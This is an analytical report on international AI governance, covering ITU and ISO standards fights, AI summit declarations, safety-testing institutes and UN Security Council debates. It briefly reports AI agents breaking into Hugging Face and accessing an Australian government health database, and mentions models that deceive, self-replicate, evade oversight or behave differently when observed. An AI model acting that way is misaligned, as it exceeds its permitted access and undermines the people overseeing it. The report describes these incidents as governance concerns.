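The ITU approves finished texts in one of two ways. On the fast track, meant for purely technical matters, it posts the text for four weeks and approves it if nobody raises a substantive comment. On the traditional track, meant for texts with policy or regulatory consequences, it first consults governments, and a single government can block approval by objecting at the study group's meeting.

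Most texts take the fast track. In July 2026, Study Group 21 sent 46 texts through the fast track and four through the traditional one, according to ITU's meeting summary (2026). The choice of track therefore determines how much attention governments pay to a text.

### How ISO and IEC make one

ISO and IEC formed their joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which may be private, as in the United States, or part of the government, as in China. The American body provides the secretariat, but the first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post, and the first meeting was in Beijing, so neither country controlled the committee, even at the start.

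A standard normally passes through five stages:

1. A national body or another eligible organisation proposes a project. Members vote on it, and several must promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a working draft.
3. The committee circulates a committee draft, and national bodies send comments until they reach broad agreement.
4. All national bodies vote on a Draft International Standard over 12 weeks.
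5. If that vote leads to technical changes, the members vote once more on a final text. ISO and IEC then publish it.

The draft in stage 4 passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from other national bodies, are against. Participating members are the bodies that have committed themselves to the committee's work. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

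Suppose 30 participating members take part in a ballot and two abstain, while eight other national bodies also vote.

| Group | In favour | Against | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 21 | 7 | 75% in favour | At least 66.7% in favour |
| All national bodies that voted | 25 | 11 | 30.6% against | No more than 25% against |

The draft fails, although three-quarters of the most involved countries support it. If three of the eight other bodies voted against it without giving technical reasons, their votes would not count. That would leave 8 against out of 33, or 24.2 per cent, and the draft would pass. A country that objects to a draft on human rights grounds therefore has to identify a faulty clause and explain the fault in technical terms for its vote against to count.

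China has one vote in this system, as does Luxembourg. Each of the European Union's 27 members has a vote, so European countries can block a draft fairly easily if they agree.

### Why voluntary standards bind

A ministry buying cameras can reject bidders that do not meet a particular standard. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on government procurement requires its parties to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist, though China has not joined that agreement.

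The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to prove compliance itself, which usually costs more.

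The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to the most countries. It requires members to base product rules on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a rule follows an international standard and pursues a recognised aim such as safety, the WTO presumes that it does not obstruct trade unnecessarily.

Peru used the duty against the European Union in a dispute over sardines. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed sellers to use it, with a qualifier, for others. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the EU because it had not based its rule on the standard. A government could face a similar complaint if its rules for AI cameras ignored an ITU or ISO standard. The agreement covers goods, however, so it is less clear whether it applies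 when a company sells a model as an online service.

ITIF thinks people exaggerate the danger of bad standards. It argues that the United States or Britain could refuse to use a standard that allowed ethnic profiling, and that companies would then abandon it because key markets had rejected it. This is convincing for large, rich markets, but a country without its own standards experts is in a weaker position. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital told the Financial Times, in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves.

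### The facial-recognition proposals

The best-known dispute over Chinese standards concerns a draft on facial recognition that became public in December 2019. Leaked documents obtained by the Financial Times showed that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance.

ITU records show that the work had begun two years earlier, in September 2017, when China Telecom proposed a project on face recognition systems. That November the ITU registered what was probably the same project under the title *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017).

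According to ITIF, the companies' draft required systems to store detected features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database. The draft also suggested that police could check people in public places and compare a national list of fugitives with the local population. Human rights lawyers objected that the companies had moved from technical specification into policy. A specification normally sets how accurately a system should match faces. A requirement to record race means that every compliant system can be used for ethnic profiling, whether or not the buyer wants this.

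In March 2020 the study group moved the project to the traditional track, which gave every government the power to block it. A year later, 19 European states and the EU proposed ending the work, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). Britain separately proposed deleting it, in a document the ITU lists under a title that mentions British "concerns". The United States sponsored neither proposal. The group stopped work in April 2021 without adopting a standard.

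Related standards went through before and after that decision.

| Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Big-data analysis of surveillance video, including event detection and "status prediction" | Approved in May 2019 |
| General requirements for video surveillance | Approved in November 2019 |
| Face recognition in surveillance systems | Dropped in April 2021 |
| Edge computing for surveillance, which analyses video close to the camera | Adopted in June 2021 |

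Objectors may have little time to act on a proposed standard. According to the ITU's *Requirements for big data enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), the study group consented to the big-data standard on 29 March 2019 and the ITU approved it 46 days later, on 14 May. Europe's campaign stopped the most intrusive draft, but the wider surveillance programme continued.

ITIF argues that giving governments the formal decisions at the ITU lets authoritarian states push proposals that open, industry-led bodies would reject. It also reports that civil society groups rarely attend the ITU's standards meetings. But government membership also helped the draft's opponents. Once the draft was on the traditional track, European governments could threaten to block it, which companies or charities could not have done.

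Standards bodies that ITIF trusts also routinely work on facial recognition. ISO and IEC have a standard on biometrics in video surveillance, mainly face recognition. It includes guidance on choosing cameras and compiling watchlists, according to iTeh Standards' *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*. Their biometrics committee has also produced a standard for testing systems for bias, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 37 Business Plan 2023* (2024). A police force could use either standard well or badly. The ITU draft differed from these standards by including an instruction to record race.

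### Evaluation and agent standards in 2026

The ITU's current AI work deals more with testing models and connecting AI agents. At its July 2026 meeting, Study Group 21 advanced assessment criteria for foundation models that handle images, metrics for evaluating the basic computing operations in language models, and a framework for helping AI agents work together. It also began a technical report on infrastructure for agents.

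A benchmarking workshop at the ITU's AI for Good summit the same month built on this work. There the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched an international initiative on evaluating foundation models. Tanner and colleagues report that it called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity.

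CAICT has a strong position in the ITU's AI group. Study Group 21 opened ten new work items on AI-enabled multimedia in July. Eight have mainly or entirely Chinese editors, including at least one from CAICT on each. The other two, from Brazil, cover trustworthy media in public digital services and fighting forest fires.

ITU standards could help China with its 2025 proposal that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. A foreign regulator would find it easier to accept a test done in Beijing if the laboratory followed an ITU standard. Whether that improved safety would depend on what the test measured. A model can score well on image recognition without anyone having checked whether it helps users make weapons or behaves differently when observed.

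The United States relies on direct agreements with companies for much of its AI testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Tanner and colleagues note that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements give American evaluators access to frontier models, which an ITU study group lacks, but other governments have no say in how the tests work.

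CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols. American companies already had a head start. In 2024, Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, and developers adopted it without waiting for a formal standards body. An ITU framework on agents may therefore arrive after most developers have chosen a protocol.

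Participants at the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might split on standards for AI agents. A split would matter more for agents than for many other technologies, because an agent has to prove its identity and permissions to systems it has never dealt with. If Chinese and American agents did that in incompatible ways, companies would need software to translate between them, and each piece of that software would be another place where security could fail.

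Tanner and colleagues list among the summer's successes the approval of the first standard from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The committee had fallen well behind schedule, which was one reason the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Commission must still list the standard before companies that follow it gain a legal presumption of compliance. If it does, foreign companies selling to Europe will have a strong reason to follow a standard that few countries outside Europe could vote on.

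### How much influence the numbers show

Claims that China is capturing standards bodies rest largely on counts of posts and proposals. In 2020 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, reported that the number of ISO committee secretariats held by China had risen by 73 per cent since 2011. The increase was real, but it began from a low starting point, and Germany and the United States each still held more. A secretariat, which administers a committee, has to act neutrally, though it influences schedules and agendas.

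At one meeting of Study Group 21, the chair, Noah Luo, worked for Huawei, but the 11 vice-chairs came from 11 other countries, including Britain, India, Kenya and the United States. Three of the six people who chaired or co-chaired its working parties were Japanese, and one was Chinese.

The shares also vary greatly by subject. At least six of the seven new work items on intelligent visual systems have editors from Chinese organisations. The editors of the five items on coding images, video and other signals come mostly from Dolby, Apple, Intel and Germany's Fraunhofer institutes. Western companies still write the standards for compressing video on billions of phones and televisions, and these standards probably matter more commercially than most of the new AI texts.

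Some of the Chinese projects do justify concern. China Telecom is leading work on AI agents for video surveillance, and Dahua is leading work on surveillance cameras that run foundation models on the device. The United States placed Dahua under export restrictions in 2019 over its alleged role in repression in Xinjiang. Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, who appears to have been an editor of the abandoned facial-recognition draft, now co-chairs the working party responsible for these projects. The project titles don't mention faces or ethnicity, so governments would have to read the drafts to know whether they repeat the earlier draft's problem.

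Other items under the same heading concern power lines, electrical substations and petrochemical plants. State Grid, China's main electricity company, wants to use cameras to find faults in its equipment, and a shared specification lets it buy from several suppliers. Another group of Chinese editors is writing standards for software that coordinates AI computing across different platforms. These standards would help companies that cannot freely buy Nvidia's chips and have to combine chips from several domestic makers. They serve a national interest, but so do most companies' proposals, and users elsewhere could benefit from having more suppliers.

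Counting proposals also favors members that submit many, whether or not the proposals become standards. Study Group 21 abandoned eight projects at the July meeting, five of them on AI, including one on generated text. Even an adopted standard may have little effect. In 2012, the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic, and included an option for inspecting encrypted traffic. Critics feared that governments would use the standard for surveillance, but ITIF says it is unclear who, if anyone, uses it.

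Measuring adoption properly would require comparing the proposals each country made with those that became standards, then checking whether anyone bought products that followed them. The ITU restricts access to many contributions to its members, so even the first step is difficult for outsiders.

In 2019, Huawei officials proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic architecture. ITIF's account of the proposal suggests that coordination and numbers do not guarantee success. ITIF says China tried to obtain a joint Asian proposal, failed, and persuaded Malaysia to lead instead, while using technology projects in Africa to build support there. American and European officials noticed late but still organised enough opposition to stop the proposal. The attempt supports the charge that Beijing combines aid, companies and diplomacy in a way few governments can, but its failure is evidence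 that other members will resist when they understand the consequences.

The remaining concern, narrower than capture of the whole system, is that standards may pass without input from the countries most likely to adopt them. Only 35 of the ITU's 194 member countries sent people to the July meeting of Study Group 21, and a draft that attracts no attention can pass in weeks on the fast track.

### The contest for ITU posts

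ITU member states elect the organization's leaders at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. They choose the Secretary-General, a deputy and the directors of the radio, standards and development bureaus. They also elect the 48-member Council, which oversees the budget, and the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which interprets treaty rules on radio spectrum.

Zhao Houlin of China was Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union from 2015 to 2022. He won his second term unopposed, with 176 votes from the 178 states present (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). American critics accused him of favouring Chinese interests, and in 2019 he publicly questioned whether Washington had proof for its security warnings about Huawei. A Secretary-General can promote subjects, influence staffing and decide whom the agency invites, but cannot approve a standard. Chaesub Lee, a South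 Korean, ran the standards bureau throughout Zhao's tenure, so the surveillance texts of those years are poor evidence of what a Chinese leader can achieve.

In the 2022 election to lead the ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had run its development bureau, defeated Russia's Rashid Ismailov by 139 votes to 25. Industry officials had expected her to win but not by so much, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). Ismailov probably lost votes because Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier.

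Bogdan-Martin won a second term as ITU chief unopposed in Doha in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The race for deputy was closer and was still undecided after two rounds of voting, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026).

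| Post | Elected in 2022 | Elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Tomas Lamanauskas, Lithuania | Adel Darwish, Bahrain |
| Standards bureau | Seizo Onoe, Japan | Seizo Onoe, Japan |
| Radio bureau | Mario Maniewicz, Uruguay | Eric Fournier, France |
| Development bureau | Cosmas Zavazava, Zimbabwe | Nele Leosk, Estonia |

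*ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) describes the election result as leaving democracies in control of the agency's leadership. Four of the five winners are from democracies, but the fifth is from Bahrain, a monarchy whose government tightly restricts opposition. Africa lost its only top post when Leosk defeated Zavazava, an awkward outcome for an agency that aims to help developing countries with AI. The United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, and Russia won none.

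Alexander, a former American official who worked on internet governance, also thinks open conflict over control of the internet is fading at the ITU. The conference only partly supports this view, since some governments arrived with proposals to reopen talks on the treaty that divided the ITU in Dubai in 2012, while others wanted to end its review, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates resolved the dispute, and the agency limited access to the provisional texts.

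Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the 179 states in Doha agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. These priorities give the American-led secretariat a mandate for AI work until 2030, but the study groups will still write the standards. Study Group 21 next meets in Geneva in April 2027.

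## AI summits and groups of like-minded states

Any ITU member state may attend ITU conferences, whereas the host of an AI summit controls the guest list, the theme and the first draft of the declaration. Over the four summits held since 2023, the number of countries endorsing the main declaration rose from 28 to 90, and warnings about severe risks disappeared from the text. Smaller groups of countries, mostly without China, have continued the technical work on safety.

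### How a summit produces a declaration

Officials settle nearly all the wording of summit statements before the leaders arrive. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, but EU governments had already approved its statement in a written vote that closed on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A year later, EU delegations received India's revised draft nine days before the leaders' session in New Delhi. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still used "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the endorsing countries. Besides replacing these, India changed little except spelling and grammar before it published the final text.

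Invited countries can influence a declaration earlier, through working groups. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University took part in the New Delhi working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to the university's I-AIIG (*I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events*, 2026).

Once the text of a summit declaration is final, a government can endorse it, decline, or join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley declaration after almost a year. It cannot ask for a recorded vote, and its refusal does not stop other governments from endorsing the text. The declarations cover only civilian AI. Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of summits.

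| Summit | Endorsed the main text | Notable absences | Language on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China, Russia | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom, Russia | None |
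| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No major power | None |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain invited China to the first summit despite objections within the governing Conservative Party. Days earlier, it had emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an accusation he denied. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. Former prime minister Liz Truss replied that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there, the South China Morning Post reported. But the summit's declaration contained hardly any duties that China could break. It was valuable because it got Beijing and Washington to describe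 the danger in the same words.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments named misuse and loss of control as risks of frontier AI and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding and to meet again.

Britain kept China out of the more practical part of the summit. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the countries. So even at the first summit, the group that planned to test models was smaller than the group that agreed on a warning.

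The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Ministers from a wider group then went further than anyone had at Bletchley. In their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they described models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

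China joined the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, according to The Independent. Its reasons are unclear, but the statement may have appealed less to China because the ministers planned to work largely through national AI safety institutes, and China did not have one at the time. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 that signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

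### Why Washington and London declined the Paris text

The positions were reversed in Paris, where China signed and the United States and Britain refused. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with a list of 60 signatories. Other counts differ slightly, partly because Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes organisations such as the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

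France had shifted the summit's focus from safety to "action", meaning open models, energy, jobs and technology in the public interest. The statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it set no thresholds. The only specific risk signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content.

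A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement the government could disagree with. His comment is compatible with the official explanation for not signing, which concerned what France had left out. Britain did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

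The Trump administration reportedly disliked the summit statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The signatories also reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Vice President JD Vance argued in his Paris speech for moving the conversation from safety to opportunity, so a stronger passage on severe risks might have persuaded Britain to sign but would probably not have persuaded the United States.

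### Why both rivals endorsed New Delhi's

The final New Delhi total is 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) names them all. Lower figures come from earlier dates:

- On 21 February 2026, the day India released the text, 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).
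- The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh.
- Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- Colombia, which appears only on the ministry's list, makes 92.

Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Governments with such deep disagreements could accept the text because it required little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety". The 2023 declaration referred to catastrophic harm, whereas the signatories of this one noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important".

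The declaration also omits the references to the UN, gender equality and human rights that had troubled Washington in Paris, and it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes global governance. There was also a commercial motive, since Kratsios was in New Delhi to offer American technology to developing countries and offending the host would not have helped him. He welcomed the summits' move away from safety, though he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic.

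The best evidence of Beijing's reasons for agreeing to India's declaration is the speech by Chen Jiachang, China's vice minister of science and technology. He asked governments to carry out the UN's 2024 resolution on capacity-building and to support AI in the Global South, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. The declaration covers affordable access, training and open-source applications, and calls for "respecting national sovereignty". China could therefore present it as support for its programme, while the United States could present it as a rejection of central control. As with the two UN resolutions of 2024, their agreement on a text is weak evidence that they agree on AI governance.

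Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second Global Dialogue. President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that the summit would focus on international law, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The official announcement in August 2026 did not mention law. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with "responsible and safe use" as one of two priorities. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

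### The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held its presidency, and agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Because nobody could tell whether companies followed the code, the G7 added a reporting framework. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD does not inspect the models, so readers have to rely on what companies report, but they can compare the answers and notice when a company avoids a question.

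Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, evaluated the early responses and recommended changes to the framework. The May 2026 version draws on additional data sources, according to Tanner and colleagues, and its supporters want more use of the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. At Évian a month later, G7 leaders concentrated on protecting children, with commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated sexual abuse images, and did not take up the process. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, but not China.

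In 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's AI Principles. China therefore accepted ideas written by an organization it does not belong to, although they were general enough to require little change at home.

The Council of Europe's convention is the most legally ambitious text from these groups. The organisation's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico. China did not take part. Governments that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether to ban some uses.

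The Council of Europe's AI treaty gives governments leeway over how they apply it to private companies and has exemptions for defence and national security. These provisions made the treaty easier for governments to accept, but they leave gaps in its coverage of the companies and agencies that use some of the most powerful AI systems. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the treaty's rules do not bind the country unless it also ratifies.

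### Government testing institutes and China's counterparts

After the Bletchley summit, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and other governments copied it. Ten founding members launched a network of these bodies in San Francisco in November 2024, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

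In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping "safety" from the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in it.

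The network completed its first guidance in 2026, timed to coincide with a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep records, make results from different laboratories comparable, and handle elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. Two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts, so a careless test may miss a dangerous ability.

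China is not a member, and it has built several bodies of its own instead of a single institute. In Paris in February 2025, Chinese universities and laboratories presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the institutes abroad. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a framework for managing frontier risks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released the second version of that framework in July 2026. The Chinese initiative to pool model evaluations, launched in Geneva that month, lets foreign organisations work with the Chinese side.

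Chinese and foreign researchers have kept some contact. Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua attended a session on frontier AI safety science that Brookings co-hosted in New Delhi, and met experts from Oxford. Such meetings let researchers compare methods, but Chinese evaluators do not get the network's unpublished work, and the network's members have no agreed way to check Chinese tests.

### The International AI Safety Report

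China takes part in the summits' main scientific work, a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The governments at Bletchley asked for the review, and Britain commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, leads it, and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) hosts its secretariat.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report. The panel gives technical comments, but the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content, so governments can object to a finding but cannot remove it.

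China nominated a panel member, and the state-run China Daily named the country among the report's backers. The United States supported the report's first edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* does not include the United States in its list of the panel's countries.

The report may have had some effect in Beijing. Participants in a meeting described by Tanner and colleagues noted that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law and are driving further work to track those risks. The shared categories make it easier for officials on both sides to discuss the same problem, though they do not prove that the report caused the Chinese rules.

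### Speed, exclusion and the host's reward

Small groups have moved faster than the UN. Leaders in Seoul said on 21 May 2024 that they aimed to create a network of institutes, and its members launched it six months later. The UN took almost 17 months from promising a Scientific Panel to appointing its members, although it had to satisfy far more governments.

The need for trust is a better reason than speed for keeping some work within a small group. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on weapons or hacking, as UK AISI says it does. Governments can share that material only with partners they expect to protect it. Decisions about general principles involve no secrets, so the same argument does not justify leaving most countries out of them. The network has one African member and none from Latin America.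 Even the New Delhi declaration, the most widely endorsed summit text, has the support of fewer than half of the UN's members and only 12 of Africa's 54 states.

The warnings disappeared after Bletchley more because of the change of government in Washington and the hosts' choice of subject than because the summits let in more countries. China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had all accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm at Bletchley.

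Hosting a summit gives countries that cannot match American or Chinese computing power a year or so of influence over the agenda, and often investment too. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments around its summit, according to CSIS. India's summit drew 300,000 people, and the country joined Pax Silica the same week. The headline of Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a $200 billion boost for India. These sums are promises, and some of the money might have come anyway. Fortune also found mixed feelings among those who had hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers shape AI. The Swiss government expects the Geneva summit to strengthen Switzerland's standing as a research centre and let it promote international law.

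A host's influence over what the summits discuss fades quickly. South Korea's plan for risk thresholds, for example, was not taken up at the Paris summit. Britain has kept more of its influence because it paid for institutions that outlasted its summit at Bletchley. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits Britain with providing the model for other countries' safety institutes and with funding the scientific report that the UN's panel builds on. Two years after the summit, Britain still ran the report's secretariat and had just taken over coordinating the institutes' network.

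## The Security Council, military AI talks and the US-China channel

The AI summits and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue cover only civilian uses of AI. Governments discuss weapons and other security questions elsewhere, mostly in forums where one state can block a decision. In November 2026, 128 states meeting in Geneva could not agree to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The same week, according to the US Treasury Secretary, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

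### Why security has a separate track

The exclusion of military uses began with the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, and negotiators carried it over into the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia went further and argued that autonomous weapons belong only in the expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where it can block any decision. It voted against also taking them up in the Assembly.

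The three powers probably had similar motives. Armed forces keep their best systems secret, and a critical finding by independent scientists could strengthen demands for a ban. Many developing countries also benefited, because a dispute over drones could have delayed texts on training and computing power.

The boundary is hard to maintain for frontier AI because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both companies and armies. In September 2026 the Scientific Panel, a civilian body, published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Later that month, one of the Panel's co-chairs warned the Security Council about the same kind of behaviour.

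### The Security Council's meetings

The Security Council has held a high-profile meeting on AI every year since 2023, and each time the country holding its rotating presidency chose the subject.

| Date | Presidency | Main outside speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
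| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

The United States and China criticised each other fairly openly at the early meetings. In December 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, warned that repressive regimes use AI surveillance against journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and opposed "discriminatory barriers" (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*).

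By September 2025 the argument had moved on to who should govern AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes members as split between central rules and national ones. Kratsios rejected centralised control at the meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) reports that Ma said the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance.

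The Council struggles to turn such debates into agreed texts. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, and a statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all 15 members. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The other eleven members, including the United States, China and Russia, were not part of it.

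### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France's foreign minister chaired the 2026 session, which the Center on International Cooperation calls the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. The case for the subject grew stronger on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

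*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that both companies would brief the Council, but apparently neither did. A French official's list, published the day before in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), had four names and no Chinese company. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the session names the same four. It is unclear whether the companies declined, Beijing preferred to speak for them, or the invitation was never firm. As a result, three Western executives presented the industry's view of the danger.

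They and Bengio asked governments for fairly specific things, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements that promote AI which is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.
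- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments.

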